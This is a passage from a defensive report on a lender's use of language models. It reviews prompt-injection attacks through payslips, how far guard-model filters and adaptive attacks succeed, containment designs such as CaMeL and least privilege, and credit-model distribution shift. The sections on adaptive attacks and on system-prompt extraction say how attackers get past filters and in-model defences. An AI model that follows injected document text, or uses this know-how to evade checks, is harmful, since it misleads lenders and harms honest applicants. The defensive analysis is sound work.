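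| Guard model | Attacks caught | Honest cases flagged | Caught, of 5 attacks | Stopped, of 995 honest applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.9% | 3 | 298 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 37.4% | 43.9% | 2 | 437 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.1% | 1 | 121 |

LLaMA Guard 4 catches the most attacks, but of the about 301 applications it flags each day, only 3 (1%) are attacks. Staff have room for only 120 more cases a day, so they could not review them all. Declining the flagged applications automatically would turn away about 298 honest applicants a day.

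GPT-OSS-Safeguard would roughly fill the spare capacity and still miss four of the five attacks. LLaMA Guard 3 flags honest applications at a higher rate than attacks, so an application it flags is less likely to be an attack than one it passes.

These results are poor mainly because attacks are rare. Honest applications outnumber them 199 to 1, so even a modest false alarm rate produces many more false alarms than detected attacks. A guard model that catches 61.1% of attacks could flag no more than about 0.3% of honest applications if at least half of the applications it flags are to be attacks.

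The lender might get better results from a filter built to detect prompt injection. The two LLaMA Guard models were designed to detect general categories of harm, such as crime and breaches of privacy. The test also included only 107 honest cases, which were requests to an agent. Payslips seldom contain anything like an instruction, so a filter might flag far fewer of them. Anthropic's results for browser agents show how much the design of safeguards matters. Its older safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%.

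A filter also needs context, because a sentence asking for payment to a new account is normal on an invoice but suspicious on a payslip. According to *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026), most filters ignore the user's request and become unreliable when an attacker rewords the instruction. Liu and colleagues' detector measures how much each sentence changes the numerical representation of the request and document together, by comparing versions with and without that sentence. They also trained it on reworded attacks.

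This detector beat earlier ones on security, usefulness or both, but there was still a trade-off between the two. Training it on more reworded attacks made it harder to fool but made the agent less useful. The best balance varied by type of work, so the lender would have to tune such a filter on its own documents. A sentence correcting an income figure would still be hard to classify, because employers sometimes print genuine corrections.

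### Attackers who adapt

A filter that performs well against known attacks may still fail against an adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to how the defence behaves. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero.

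Two of the defences change the prompt to emphasise the user's real request. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained specifically to resist injection, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%. Adaptive attacks also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of four stand-alone filters, and 71% of the time against the fourth. Combining several filters did not solve the problem, although Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as a low-overhead way to stop unsophisticated attacks.

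These attackers had large computing budgets, and when they attacked filters automatically, they received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A loan applicant learns only the outcome, perhaps days later. But an attacker can practise elsewhere on a filter that anyone can buy or download, so a lender cannot count on attackers lacking this feedback. On a subset of the tests, more than 500 human contestants, who had less information, together succeeded in every scenario, while an automated attack succeeded in 69%.

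Models have improved a great deal since then. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 includes tests against attackers who refine their methods. The table shows the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded when the models reasoned before answering.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
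| Computer use | 200 | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 comes from the models, since neither had extra safeguards in those columns. According to VentureBeat, attackers on a graphical interface succeeded against the older Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, and 57.1% of the time with safeguards on. The scenarios may differ, but the fall to 1 in 14 since then is too large to dismiss.

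These results are not directly comparable with the 95% that Nasr and colleagues found. Their attacks targeted particular defences on older models, whereas Anthropic's coding test used an attacker trained on models earlier than Opus 5, which made the test easier to pass. The results also depend on whether attempts or scenarios are counted. Only 0.56% of the coding attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but they broke a third of the scenarios. The improvement is also uneven. Claude Mythos 5 did nearly as well as Opus 5 on the successor to the competition, but without safeguards it failed in 71 of the 129 browser scenarios.

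The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no browser-based attempts succeeded with two safeguards running, but 3.7% succeeded without them. One safeguard scans incoming material for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out.

Only the first of these would help the lender much, because its model takes no action during extraction that a safeguard could block. A false $7,000 in the income field looks the same as a true one. If the scan misses the injected sentence, only a check outside the model can reveal the error.

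## Can the workflow be built so that a successful injection does little harm?

Containment means assuming that hostile text will sometimes steer the model, and designing the rest of the workflow to limit the harm when it does. It is worth doing even with a model that rarely fails. In 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an AI assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and extract its secrets, and about 6,000 attempts failed. Willison (2026), who coined the term "prompt injection", sees this in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* as a sign that training against injection is working, but still advises against any production system where an injection could cause irreversible damage. Even 6,000 failures are compatible with a success rate of about 0.05%, and some future attackers will be more skilled.

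David C recommends a rule that Willison and Baibhav Bista worked out in an online discussion: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A loan applicant may state an income but may not confirm it, approve the loan or open another customer's file, so a model that has read the applicant's payslip should not be able to do those things either.

### Limiting what the model reads and returns

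The easiest measure is to give each model only the data its task needs. The extraction model needs the payslip but not the lender's 36% threshold or other applicants' files, and it cannot disclose data it never received. The model that drafts the letter needs only the outcome and the engine's reasons. If it never receives the documents, a sentence injected into a payslip cannot reach it directly.

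The lender can also withhold from the model any text that a person could not see. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) includes an invoice on which a person sees $1,000 but simple extraction software passes 1,000,000 to the model. The paper's remedy, a tool called Prism, gives the model what a person would see. This would stop the white text in Snyk's demonstration, but not an instruction printed visibly in a payment reference.

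The next measure limits what the model may return. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two models. One reads the untrusted text and has no control over actions. The other chooses actions but receives from the first only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false answers or choices from a fixed list, none of which has room for an instruction. In the paper's shopping example, the reading model turns each customer review into two whole numbers, which rate its support for the product and its relevance. Lists of values must also be short, because a long list of numbers could encode a message.

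The lender's extraction model could return gross pay as a number and the pay period as weekly, two-weekly, twice-monthly or monthly. Ordinary code would then calculate monthly income. An employer's name is harder to restrict because it is free text. Code can match it against a list of known employers and pass on only the number of the matching entry. If nothing matches, the code can display the name to staff without passing it to another model.

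The case summary is harder to contain because a model that has read the documents writes it in free-form prose. An injected sentence could make the model write that the employer has confirmed the salary. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests that, for a similar problem in recruitment, a model that has not read the résumés should write a template with blanks, which software then fills with values from each résumé. A lender's template might give income, pay period and monthly debts. It would leave out the unusual details that make a free-form summary useful, so a reviewer would have to open the documents more often.

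### Limiting what the output can set off

The decision engine already contains some of the harm, because injected text can alter the fields the engine uses but cannot stop it from applying the 36% limit. The developers have also fixed the order of the stages in code, so text in a payslip cannot add a step.

Each component should have only the permissions its task requires, a principle called least privilege. The extraction model needs no tools or internet access, and the surrounding software should let it fill in fields for only one application. The letter model should be able to save a draft but not send it.

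Progent enforces least privilege on agents by checking each tool call against explicit rules. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested it on a small open model and part of AgentDojo, where it reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. They also tried an adaptive attack on the component that writes the rules, the only part of Progent that relies on a model, and it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The evidence is thin because they used a single attack template, which may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues also work for a company that is building its own products on this approach.

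In that test, Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model kept writing and updating the rules. The lender's components do the same job every day, so its developers can avoid most of these problems by writing the permissions once.

Payments need separate authorisation. *A2AS* (2025) describes an invoice with hidden text that makes an assistant replace the supplier's bank account with the attacker's. It recommends giving the assistant read-only access and requiring a person to confirm sensitive details such as account numbers. When the lender pays out a loan, a separate program should confirm the approval in the engine's records and take the account number from a verified customer record. If that program took the account number from the model's output, a successful injection could send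 the loan to the attacker's account.

### CaMeL and the design patterns

A general assistant cannot rely on a fixed sequence of stages, because each request needs different steps. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that addresses this case. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to email an applicant a list of missing documents. A privileged model receives only this request and writes a short program that opens the applicant's file, finds what is missing, looks up the address and sends the email. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the file and returns the values the program needs.

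An interpreter then runs the program. It labels every value with its source and permitted recipients, and checks these labels before each tool call. An instruction hidden in the file cannot add a step, because the program is already written. If the instruction supplies a different email address, the label marks it as coming from an untrusted document, and a suitable policy blocks the email.

CaMeL protects the choice of steps and the movement of data. It does not verify that a value is true, and its developers explicitly exclude attacks that only produce misleading text. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's own developers demonstrated two ways to infer secret data from the program's behaviour. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports other leaks, including a flaw that made an untrusted value count as trusted once the program had inserted it into a longer piece of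 text.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include CaMeL among six patterns that restrict what an agent can do after it has read untrusted text. Some attacks remain possible under each pattern.

| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Text in the results can do nothing, but a user's own text can affect the choice |
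| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value | Falsify the value for its own document |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles placeholders, and a model without tools reads the text behind them | Falsify the value behind a placeholder |
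| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's text before the model writes its answer | Affect the initial search or request |

Map-reduce suits the lender best. In the résumé example, one isolated model reads each résumé and returns fixed fields such as years of experience. A hidden instruction cannot discredit other candidates, but it can still make the model overstate the candidate's experience, which the candidate could also do by lying on the résumé. Similarly, if a separate model reads each of the lender's documents, an injected payslip can do about as much harm as a forged one.

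### How much usefulness these designs cost

The loss depends heavily on the type of work. The table compares three measurements of CaMeL, including one from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a test of 60 open-ended tasks.

| Tasks | Completed without the protection | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, as reported by Narisetty and colleagues | 84% | 77% |
| AgentDojo's banking tasks, with GPT-5.2 (Garby and colleagues) | 66.7% | 37.5% |
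| Open-ended tasks, with GPT-4o (Li and colleagues) | 53.3% | 0% |

The first and third rows compare CaMeL with an undefended agent, while the banking row compares CaMeL with and without its policy checks. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens in the first measurement. The banking result is imprecise because it comes from 16 tasks, each run three times. The loss occurs because several tasks ask the agent to read a file and act on its contents, which a strict policy forbids.

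CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks for a different reason. It fixes its plan at the start, and all of these tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this, so AgentDojo favours designs that fix the plan in advance. No attack on CaMeL succeeded in the open-ended test either, but that is weak evidence of security because CaMeL completed none of the tasks. Other defences have the same trade-off. Wang and colleagues tested eight and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at once.

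In 2026, Garby and colleagues created a programming language in which every value carries a label. They showed with a computer-checked proof that untrusted data cannot influence protected actions unless the program explicitly endorses it. Their agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its rules, and across three models, attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. Both involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to pay whatever a file specified and the attacker had replaced the file. Rules based on where data comes from can forbid or allow all payments of this kind, but they cannot separate real bills from false ones.

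The other design, *SPA* (2026), keeps labels attached to data from one request to the next. This would help the lender, because an income figure that a model extracts on Monday may reach the decision engine on Tuesday. If the database stores only the number, nothing shows that it came from an unverified payslip.

The lender need not expect losses like those in the table, because its sequence of steps does not depend on what a payslip says and its developers can write and test it in advance.

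### The April 2026 test of nine defences

Ordinary code can also check what a model has written before anyone receives it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) compared this check with other defences in more than 20,000 attacks. They put three secrets, including an access token and a database ID, in the system prompt of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second model tried to extract the secrets, making ten attempts per round and rewriting the most successful ones for the next round.

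A scoring program gave 0.3 for each secret the chatbot revealed and smaller amounts for revealing its name or passages of its instructions. Deep and colleagues treated a score of 0.9 as critical. The ninth configuration, which had no defence, failed almost immediately.

| Defence | Round in which the leak became critical |
|---|---|
| Screening inputs with fixed patterns and a classifier | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
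| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| A stated order of priority for instructions | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output check in code | None in 500 rounds |
| All of these together | None in 500 rounds |
| All except the output check | None in 500 rounds |

Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself failed when used alone. The output check blocked any reply that contained part of the system prompt, and nothing leaked in the 15,000 attacks that Deep and colleagues report, though the six runs of 5,000 they describe would make 30,000. They conclude that application code must enforce security boundaries, and they recommend testing with tools such as those their company, Swept AI, sells.

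The last row of the table complicates that conclusion. With every defence except the output check, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the highest score was 0.1, too low for even one secret. The weak defences therefore worked much better together than alone, at least against this attacker.

The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems. Both the output check and the scoring program looked for exact pieces of the system prompt, so the check would have blocked almost anything the scoring program could recognise as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both would miss a secret the model had paraphrased, encoded or spelled out letter by letter. They also tested only direct injection, whereas the lender's attacker has to inject instructions through a document.

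Even a perfect version of this check would protect only information that the lender can list in advance. Code can search a draft letter for other customers' account numbers and confirm that the reasons match those from the decision engine, because the lender already has both. But the lender asks for a payslip because it does not know the applicant's income. If the model returns $7,000 instead of $4,800, the code has no known value to compare it with.

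### A hostile payslip with and without containment

The table shows how two versions of the workflow process the earlier applicant, who has $2,400 of monthly debts and whose injected payslip turns an income of $4,800 into $7,000. In the first version, a single agent handles the whole application and can access customer files and payments. The second uses the measures above.

| Stage | Single agent with broad permissions | Contained workflow |
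|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Records $7,000 and keeps the instruction in its context | Returns $7,000 as a number, without the instruction |
| Case summary | May state that the employer confirmed the salary | Puts $7,000 into a template |
| Decision | May approve the loan whatever the debt ratio | The engine calculates a ratio of 34% and approves |
| Letter | May include details from another customer's file | Gives the engine's outcome |
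| Payment | May pay an account named in the document | Pays the verified account |

Containment limits the damage to one application and protects the other customers and the payment account, but the applicant still gets a loan that the lender should have declined.

### Checking the income against an independent source

A false income of $7,000 passes every reasonable format check because it is a positive number, in the right currency and within the normal range. Code can also test whether gross pay minus deductions equals net pay, but an attacker can supply figures that add up. Jacob and colleagues state that their typed values do not prevent attacks that use false inputs.

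The lender therefore has to compare the income with a source that the applicant did not supply, such as a record from the employer's payroll company or a direct data feed from the applicant's bank. An uploaded bank statement is a poor substitute because it comes from the same applicant and passes through the same model, so an attacker who can fool the model with one document can probably fool it with both. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards.

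Bank deposits show take-home pay, so code should compare them with the net pay on the payslip. A payroll record may also confirm the gross figure. Code should read only the amount, date and payer from the bank feed. If a model reads the payment references to decide which deposits are wages, text written by a stranger can again steer the model. The debts need the same check, which the lender can do with a credit report.

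This comparison would be worthwhile even without attackers. In *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (2026), one of the better combinations of software still misread 3.1% of payslip fields. The comparison would also catch the applicant whose two-weekly pay of $2,215 the model recorded as monthly income.

Small differences between the payslip and the payroll record are common, because people work overtime or change jobs, and the lender cannot send them all to staff. It can instead run the decision engine twice, once with each income, and refer the case only if the outcomes differ. If the payslip shows $5,000, the payroll record shows $4,800 and debts are $1,250, the debt-to-income ratios are 25% and 26%. The engine approves both times, so staff don't need to review the case. For the hostile payslip, the ratios are 34% and 50%, the outcomes differ, and the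 case goes to staff.

Missing records are likely to be a bigger problem than conflicting ones. Suppose the two incomes lead to different outcomes in 4% of the 1,000 daily applications, and another 10% of applicants have no payroll record or bank feed. That adds 140 cases a day for staff to review, but they have room for only 120. The lender cannot let the 100 unverified applications through, because an attacker would then make sure to apply without either record. It could confirm some salaries directly with employers, or accept slower decisions for this group.

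An independent source can also be misleading. An accomplice could pay false wages into the applicant's bank account every month, and the bank feed would show those payments accurately. Payroll records are harder to fake in this way, unless the accomplice runs the company.

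## What goes wrong when the customers, the economy or the model changes?

The lender's decisions can also go wrong without an attack. An advertising campaign might bring in different applicants, unemployment might rise, or a payroll company might redesign its payslips. These are all forms of distribution shift. The language model's supplier may also replace it with a new version, which changes the system while the applicants stay the same. In each case, the lender's old test results no longer show how the current system performs.

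### Three kinds of shift

Let *x* be what the lender knows about an applicant, such as income, debts and occupation. Let *y* be the outcome, here whether the applicant defaults, meaning fails to repay. The probability of each combination of the two splits into

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*y* | *x*) × *P*(*x*).

*P*(*x*) describes the mix of applicants, and *P*(*y* | *x*) is the chance of default for an applicant with particular details.

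Statisticians call a change in *P*(*x*) alone covariate shift. Suppose 10% of salaried applicants default and 20% of gig workers do. The lender advertises in a delivery app, and the share of applicants who are gig workers rises from 10% to 40%. The overall default rate rises from 11% to 14%, although neither group has become riskier. A model trained on plenty of gig workers would still predict the right default rate for each group.

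Concept shift is a change in *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of an outcome *y* given the inputs *x*. If rents rise sharply, a tenant who earns $4,800 a month and pays $1,250 on debts looks the same on the application as a year ago but has less money left after rent. The default rate among such tenants might rise from 8% to 12%, while homeowners with the same figures repay as before. The lender then needs a new model or rule, because the old one relies on a relation between inputs and outcome that no longer holds.

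A change in the overall default rate is easier to describe with the other way of splitting the formula, *P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x* | *y*) × *P*(*y*). In label shift, *P*(*y*) changes while defaulters as a group, and repayers as a group, keep the same mix of incomes and occupations. A mild recession that hurts everyone in proportion might look like this. Each applicant's odds of default (the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment) are then multiplied by the same number:

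new odds = old odds × (new overall odds / old overall odds).

If the overall default rate rises from 15.6% to 23.3%, the multiplier is about 1.64, and an applicant whose risk was 10% now has a risk of 15.4%. *P*(*y* | *x*) has technically changed here too, but the order of applicants from safest to riskiest has not, so one adjustment corrects every prediction. That would not work in the rent example. A real recession would probably combine all three kinds of shift.

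### What reaches the language model and what reaches the engine

For the extraction model, *x* is a document and *y* is the income shown on it. A recession does not change how a payslip shows income, so the main risk to this model is a change in *x*, such as a new layout or blurrier scans. The relation between document and income changes only in special cases, such as when a payroll company moves the year-to-date total into the column that used to hold current pay, or when the lender stops counting overtime as income.

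Software that reads documents has long had trouble with unfamiliar input. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) describes an early handwriting-recognition competition in which Census workers had written the training samples and high-school students wrote the official test. Systems with error rates below 1% on the workers' handwriting did substantially worse on the students'. Those systems were much simpler than today's language models, and there is little comparable evidence on how current models handle unfamiliar payslips.

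The decision engine is exposed to all three kinds of shift. Its 36% limit does not move when rents rise, so it goes on approving tenants who have become riskier. Any shift that extraction creates also reaches the engine. If the share of applications whose payslips show the pay period on a second page grows from 1% to 10%, the engine suddenly receives many more applications with very low extracted incomes. An analyst who looked only at the engine's inputs could easily conclude that the lender's customers had become poorer.

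A model that writes summaries falls between the two, because it selects what to mention. If a large employer failed after the model's training ended, the model would have no basis for flagging that employer's name on a payslip. A model that recommended approvals would be exposed to all the same changes as the engine.

### What happened to credit models between 2007 and 2018

The best evidence on distribution shift in lending comes from conventional statistical models. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) used 1,347,681 loans issued from June 2007 to December 2018, of which about 20% defaulted. Rahman and Tabassum trained a model on the loans from before 2010, then tested four ways of maintaining it over the next nine years.

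The table gives averages over those years. AUC, which measures ranking, is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates. Recalibration adjusts the predicted probabilities but barely changes the ranking, while retraining builds a new model.

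| Maintenance | AUC | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.608 | 3.5 |
| Recalibration every year | 0.608 | 2.6 |
| Retraining every year on the previous three years | 0.661 | 2.5 |
| Updates only when measured shift passed set levels | 0.641 | 3.2 |

Rahman and Tabassum favour the last policy, which needed one retraining and two recalibrations in nine years and had the smallest swings from year to year. The evidence for it is weak. They chose the trigger levels using results from the same nine years, which a lender could not have done in 2010. The uncertainty intervals for the swings overlap across all four policies, and the interval for the unmaintained model (0.033 to 0.078) excludes the measured value of 0.032. The evidence that yearly retraining improves ranking is much clearer.

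In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which kind of shift had occurred. "Proxy-labeled" means that the models learn from whether a granted loan defaulted, as a stand-in for the applicant's creditworthiness. The researchers trained three types of conventional model on 134,804 loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3% over those three years.

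The ranking held up on the 2016 loans, with AUCs between 0.62 and 0.66, slightly higher than on held-out 2013 loans. However, the predicted probabilities were wrong by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. A manager who watched only the ranking would have seen no problem while the lender underpriced its loans. Adding a single constant to the log-odds of every score cut the error to between 0.5 and 2.9 points, roughly as expected under label shift. This correction helps diagnose the error, but the lender could not have used it at the time because it requires the 2016 default rate, which is known only later.

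Shoeibi and colleagues do not rule out concept shift. When they planted artificial changes in the data, only the largest, which altered 9.2% of the outcomes, stood out clearly, and only with one of the three model types.

The reason for the rise in defaults is also unclear. The public data leave out loans that were still running when the record closed, and nobody has documented when that was. If it closed in 2019, the data would include a five-year loan from 2016 that defaulted in 2017 but omit one whose borrower was paying on time. This alone could account for part of the apparent rise in defaults.

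The two studies seem to differ on how much retraining improves ranking. Yearly retraining raised the AUC by 0.053 in the first, but models trained on 2016 loans beat the 2013 models by at most 0.016 in the second. The first study's original model was tested under harder conditions, though, because it was trained on two and a half years of loans around the financial crisis and then used for nine years. Some of the benefit of retraining may have come from more data. Both studies appear to use the same public release of loans from LendingClub, a US online lender, so neither is an independent check on the other.

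Neither study involved a language model. Their findings apply directly to the lender's engine if it uses a statistical score, but only by analogy to a language model that recommends credit decisions. Such a model draws on general text as well as past loans, so it might degrade faster or slower than a statistical score.

### Applicants who never got a loan

LendingClub's records contain only granted loans, and every lender has the same gap in its own records. For applicants with given details, the true default rate is

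*P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y* | *x*, granted) × *P*(granted | *x*) + *P*(*y* | *x*, declined) × *P*(declined | *x*).

The lender never observes *P*(*y* | *x*, declined), the rate at which declined applicants would have defaulted. Its engine declines everyone with a debt ratio above 45%, so the lender has no repayment records for them and could not tell from its data if they became safer. Staff approve some applicants with ratios between 36% and 45%, presumably those who seem safer for reasons the structured fields do not record. Their repayments make the whole group look safer than it is.

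This gap also hides extraction errors. When the model mistakes two weeks' pay for a month's, the engine declines many good applicants whose pay is processed by one payroll company. They receive no loans, so they never appear in the records as reliable customers. The lender's default rate may even fall, because the engine is approving fewer people.

Statisticians can estimate the missing outcomes using methods known as reject inference, but these rest on assumptions about declined applicants that the lender cannot test with its own data. A more direct method is to lend to a small random sample of the people the engine would decline. If the engine declines 250 applicants a day, a 2% sample means 1,250 extra loans a year. If 30% of those borrowers default, the lender has about 375 bad loans, so the method is expensive, and the results take years to arrive.

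### When the model has already read the answers

Firms often backtest a system, which means running it on past data as if the outcomes were still unknown. But a language model's training text may include later reports of those outcomes. A good score may then reflect memorization, which would hide any weakness in new conditions.

Tests of language models on public loan data are especially vulnerable to error because the models may already have seen the data in training. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) used about 396,000 public LendingClub loans from 2007 to 2016. The researchers removed the issue date and split the loans at random, so the test loans came from the same years as the training loans. This design cannot reveal a change over time, even if the models had never seen the data. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) examined five papers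 that used public tables and found that none had checked whether the models had already seen those tables. One of the tables was German Credit, a common test set for loan decisions. Checking is also hard, because tests for word-for-word recall miss prior exposure in smaller models, according to *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025).

A language model can predict badly even when the outcomes were probably in its training data. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5 with a simple prompt predicted that lenders would write off 1.7% of loans, but the actual figure was 12.3%. Conventional models did better. GPT-3.5 is very old, so this result is weak evidence of how well current models would do.

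Memory is a bigger problem in trading, because market prices are public and widely repeated. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) describes work that found models can recite S&P 500 prices from before their training cutoff (the date their training text ends). *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites a finding that much of the excess return attributed to language models vanishes after correcting for such knowledge and for survivorship bias, the error of testing only on companies that still exist. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) points out that future information can also enter through the documents a model looks up, since publishers can edit a web page after its stated date. Telling the model to ignore later events only partly works, according to research cited in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026).

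A better test uses events from after the models' training cutoffs. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, could use US households' earlier survey answers to predict their spending, earnings and work. On numerical questions, the models did about as well on data released after 16 February 2026, which is later than most of their cutoffs, as on earlier data. Huang and colleagues suggest that training text may seldom contain the outcomes of individual households.

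A conventional model trained separately for each task still ranked first, narrowly ahead of Fable 5.1. When the models had to choose from a fixed set of outcomes, three leading ones chose the most common outcome too often. In one task, these three predicted that 94% to 100% of unemployed workers would still be unemployed a month later, but only half were. On questions about policy changes and income shocks, the models instead tended to predict stronger reactions than households reported. The three predicted that a household would spend or donate 30% to 40% of a permanent 10% rise in income, while the median household answered 5%. The results on later data are decent evidence against memorisation, but they cover only a few months, so they are weak evidence that the models would cope with a recession.

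Outside finance, *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) reports the opposite result for four models that predicted whether cancer trials would be completed. Their AUCs were 0.14 to 0.24 lower on trials resolved after the cutoff of GPT-5.5, one of the four. Trial results are public, so the models may have memorised the earlier ones, although the later trials may also have been harder to predict. A lender's own loan records are private, like the household surveys, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them, but its training data may still show which employers failed and when unemployment jumped.

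The cutoff is often uncertain. For Claude Sonnet 4, the developer gave January 2025, while the model's own answer was April 2024. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which looks for the point where a model's knowledge of recent events drops, found two such drops, in February 2023 and December 2024. *FinCutBench* (2026) does something similar with monthly questions about financial facts. The lender should leave a margin after the stated date and should not rely on asking the model.

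When outcomes take a long time to appear, there is very little data to test a model on. *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (2026) compared models' company ratings with later share returns. For twelve-month returns, only two test periods fell wholly after the Claude model's cutoff, and none fell wholly after GPT-5.4-mini's. Loan outcomes take longer still, and there appears to be no published test that follows current language models on loans granted after their cutoff. A three-year loan may also outlast the model. Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku in March 2024 and withdrew it from its own service in April 2026, 25 months later.

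### A supplier changes or withdraws the model

A lender that requests a model by its general name may get a different model from one month to the next. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) report that the name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. They checked what nine suppliers disclose about such changes. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, and five explain how to stay on a fixed one.

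Fixing the model version removes the most obvious risk, but the supplier can still change the software around the model, such as its content filters or the rules that route requests. None of the nine suppliers gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them is the one in the published safety tests. The same model can also behave differently on different hosts, because Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not. One host, Replicate, labels every deployment with a fingerprint computed from its contents, which shows that suppliers could offer better proof. Abraham and Bucknall relied on public documents, so they measured what suppliers disclose, not how often models change without notice.

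Model updates can have large effects. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's program code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change in the version name. That measure depends on formatting as well as skill. The lender's software also depends on formatting, because it expects income in a particular field as a plain number. An update that makes the model write "$4,800 per month" there could stop the workflow even if the model reads payslips better than before. An update could also make the model refuse documents that it used to accept.

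A bank's usual controls on software changes may miss a supplier's update to the model. They start when someone at the bank proposes a change, and *Recursive Governance* (2026) notes that a supplier's release is not such an event. The bank can measure an update's effect by running the same stored applications through both versions and calculating the share whose outcomes differ. *RADE* (2026) writes this as the probability that *g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*), where the two terms are the outcomes for application *x* under the old and new versions. If 30 of 1,000 applications change outcome, the value is 3%. This measure misses errors that don't change the outcome, such as an extracted income that moves from $4,800 to $5,200 without crossing a threshold, so the bank should compare the extracted fields too.

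Suppliers also withdraw old models. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers get at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired, and requests fail after the retirement date. OpenAI announced on 2 June 2026 that it would shut down one image model on 1 December, about six months later. Retirement dates can depend on the host. Amazon's cloud service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it.

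Sixty days is a short time to test a replacement model on every kind of payslip, and the lender's fallback design should cover what to run in the meantime. After the old model is withdrawn, the lender may be unable to run it again. If an applicant then complains two years after being turned down, the lender will have only its stored records to explain the decision.

### Changed instructions, reference documents and wording

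The lender can change the model's behaviour without changing the model itself. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists prompts and reference documents among the things that can alter a regulated product while its code stays the same. Suppose the extraction model uses the lender's guide to what counts as income. If an employee rewrites the guide to exclude overtime, the model will report lower incomes for the same payslips. A prompt that includes today's date also changes every day, and *Dating the Model* (2026) found that a date hidden in the system prompt affects a model's answers.

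Applicants may also learn which wording improves their chances of approval. Lenders' letters tell them why they were declined, and they can share what they learn online. If a summary describes deposits marked "salary" as wages, some applicants will ask relatives to write that word on their transfers. A filter for prompt injection won't catch this, because the payment reference contains no instruction to the model. As the trick spreads, the word becomes a less reliable sign of steady employment, which is concept shift caused by the lender's own process. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is with language models, but people do adapt to rules once they know them.

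### Different answers to the same document

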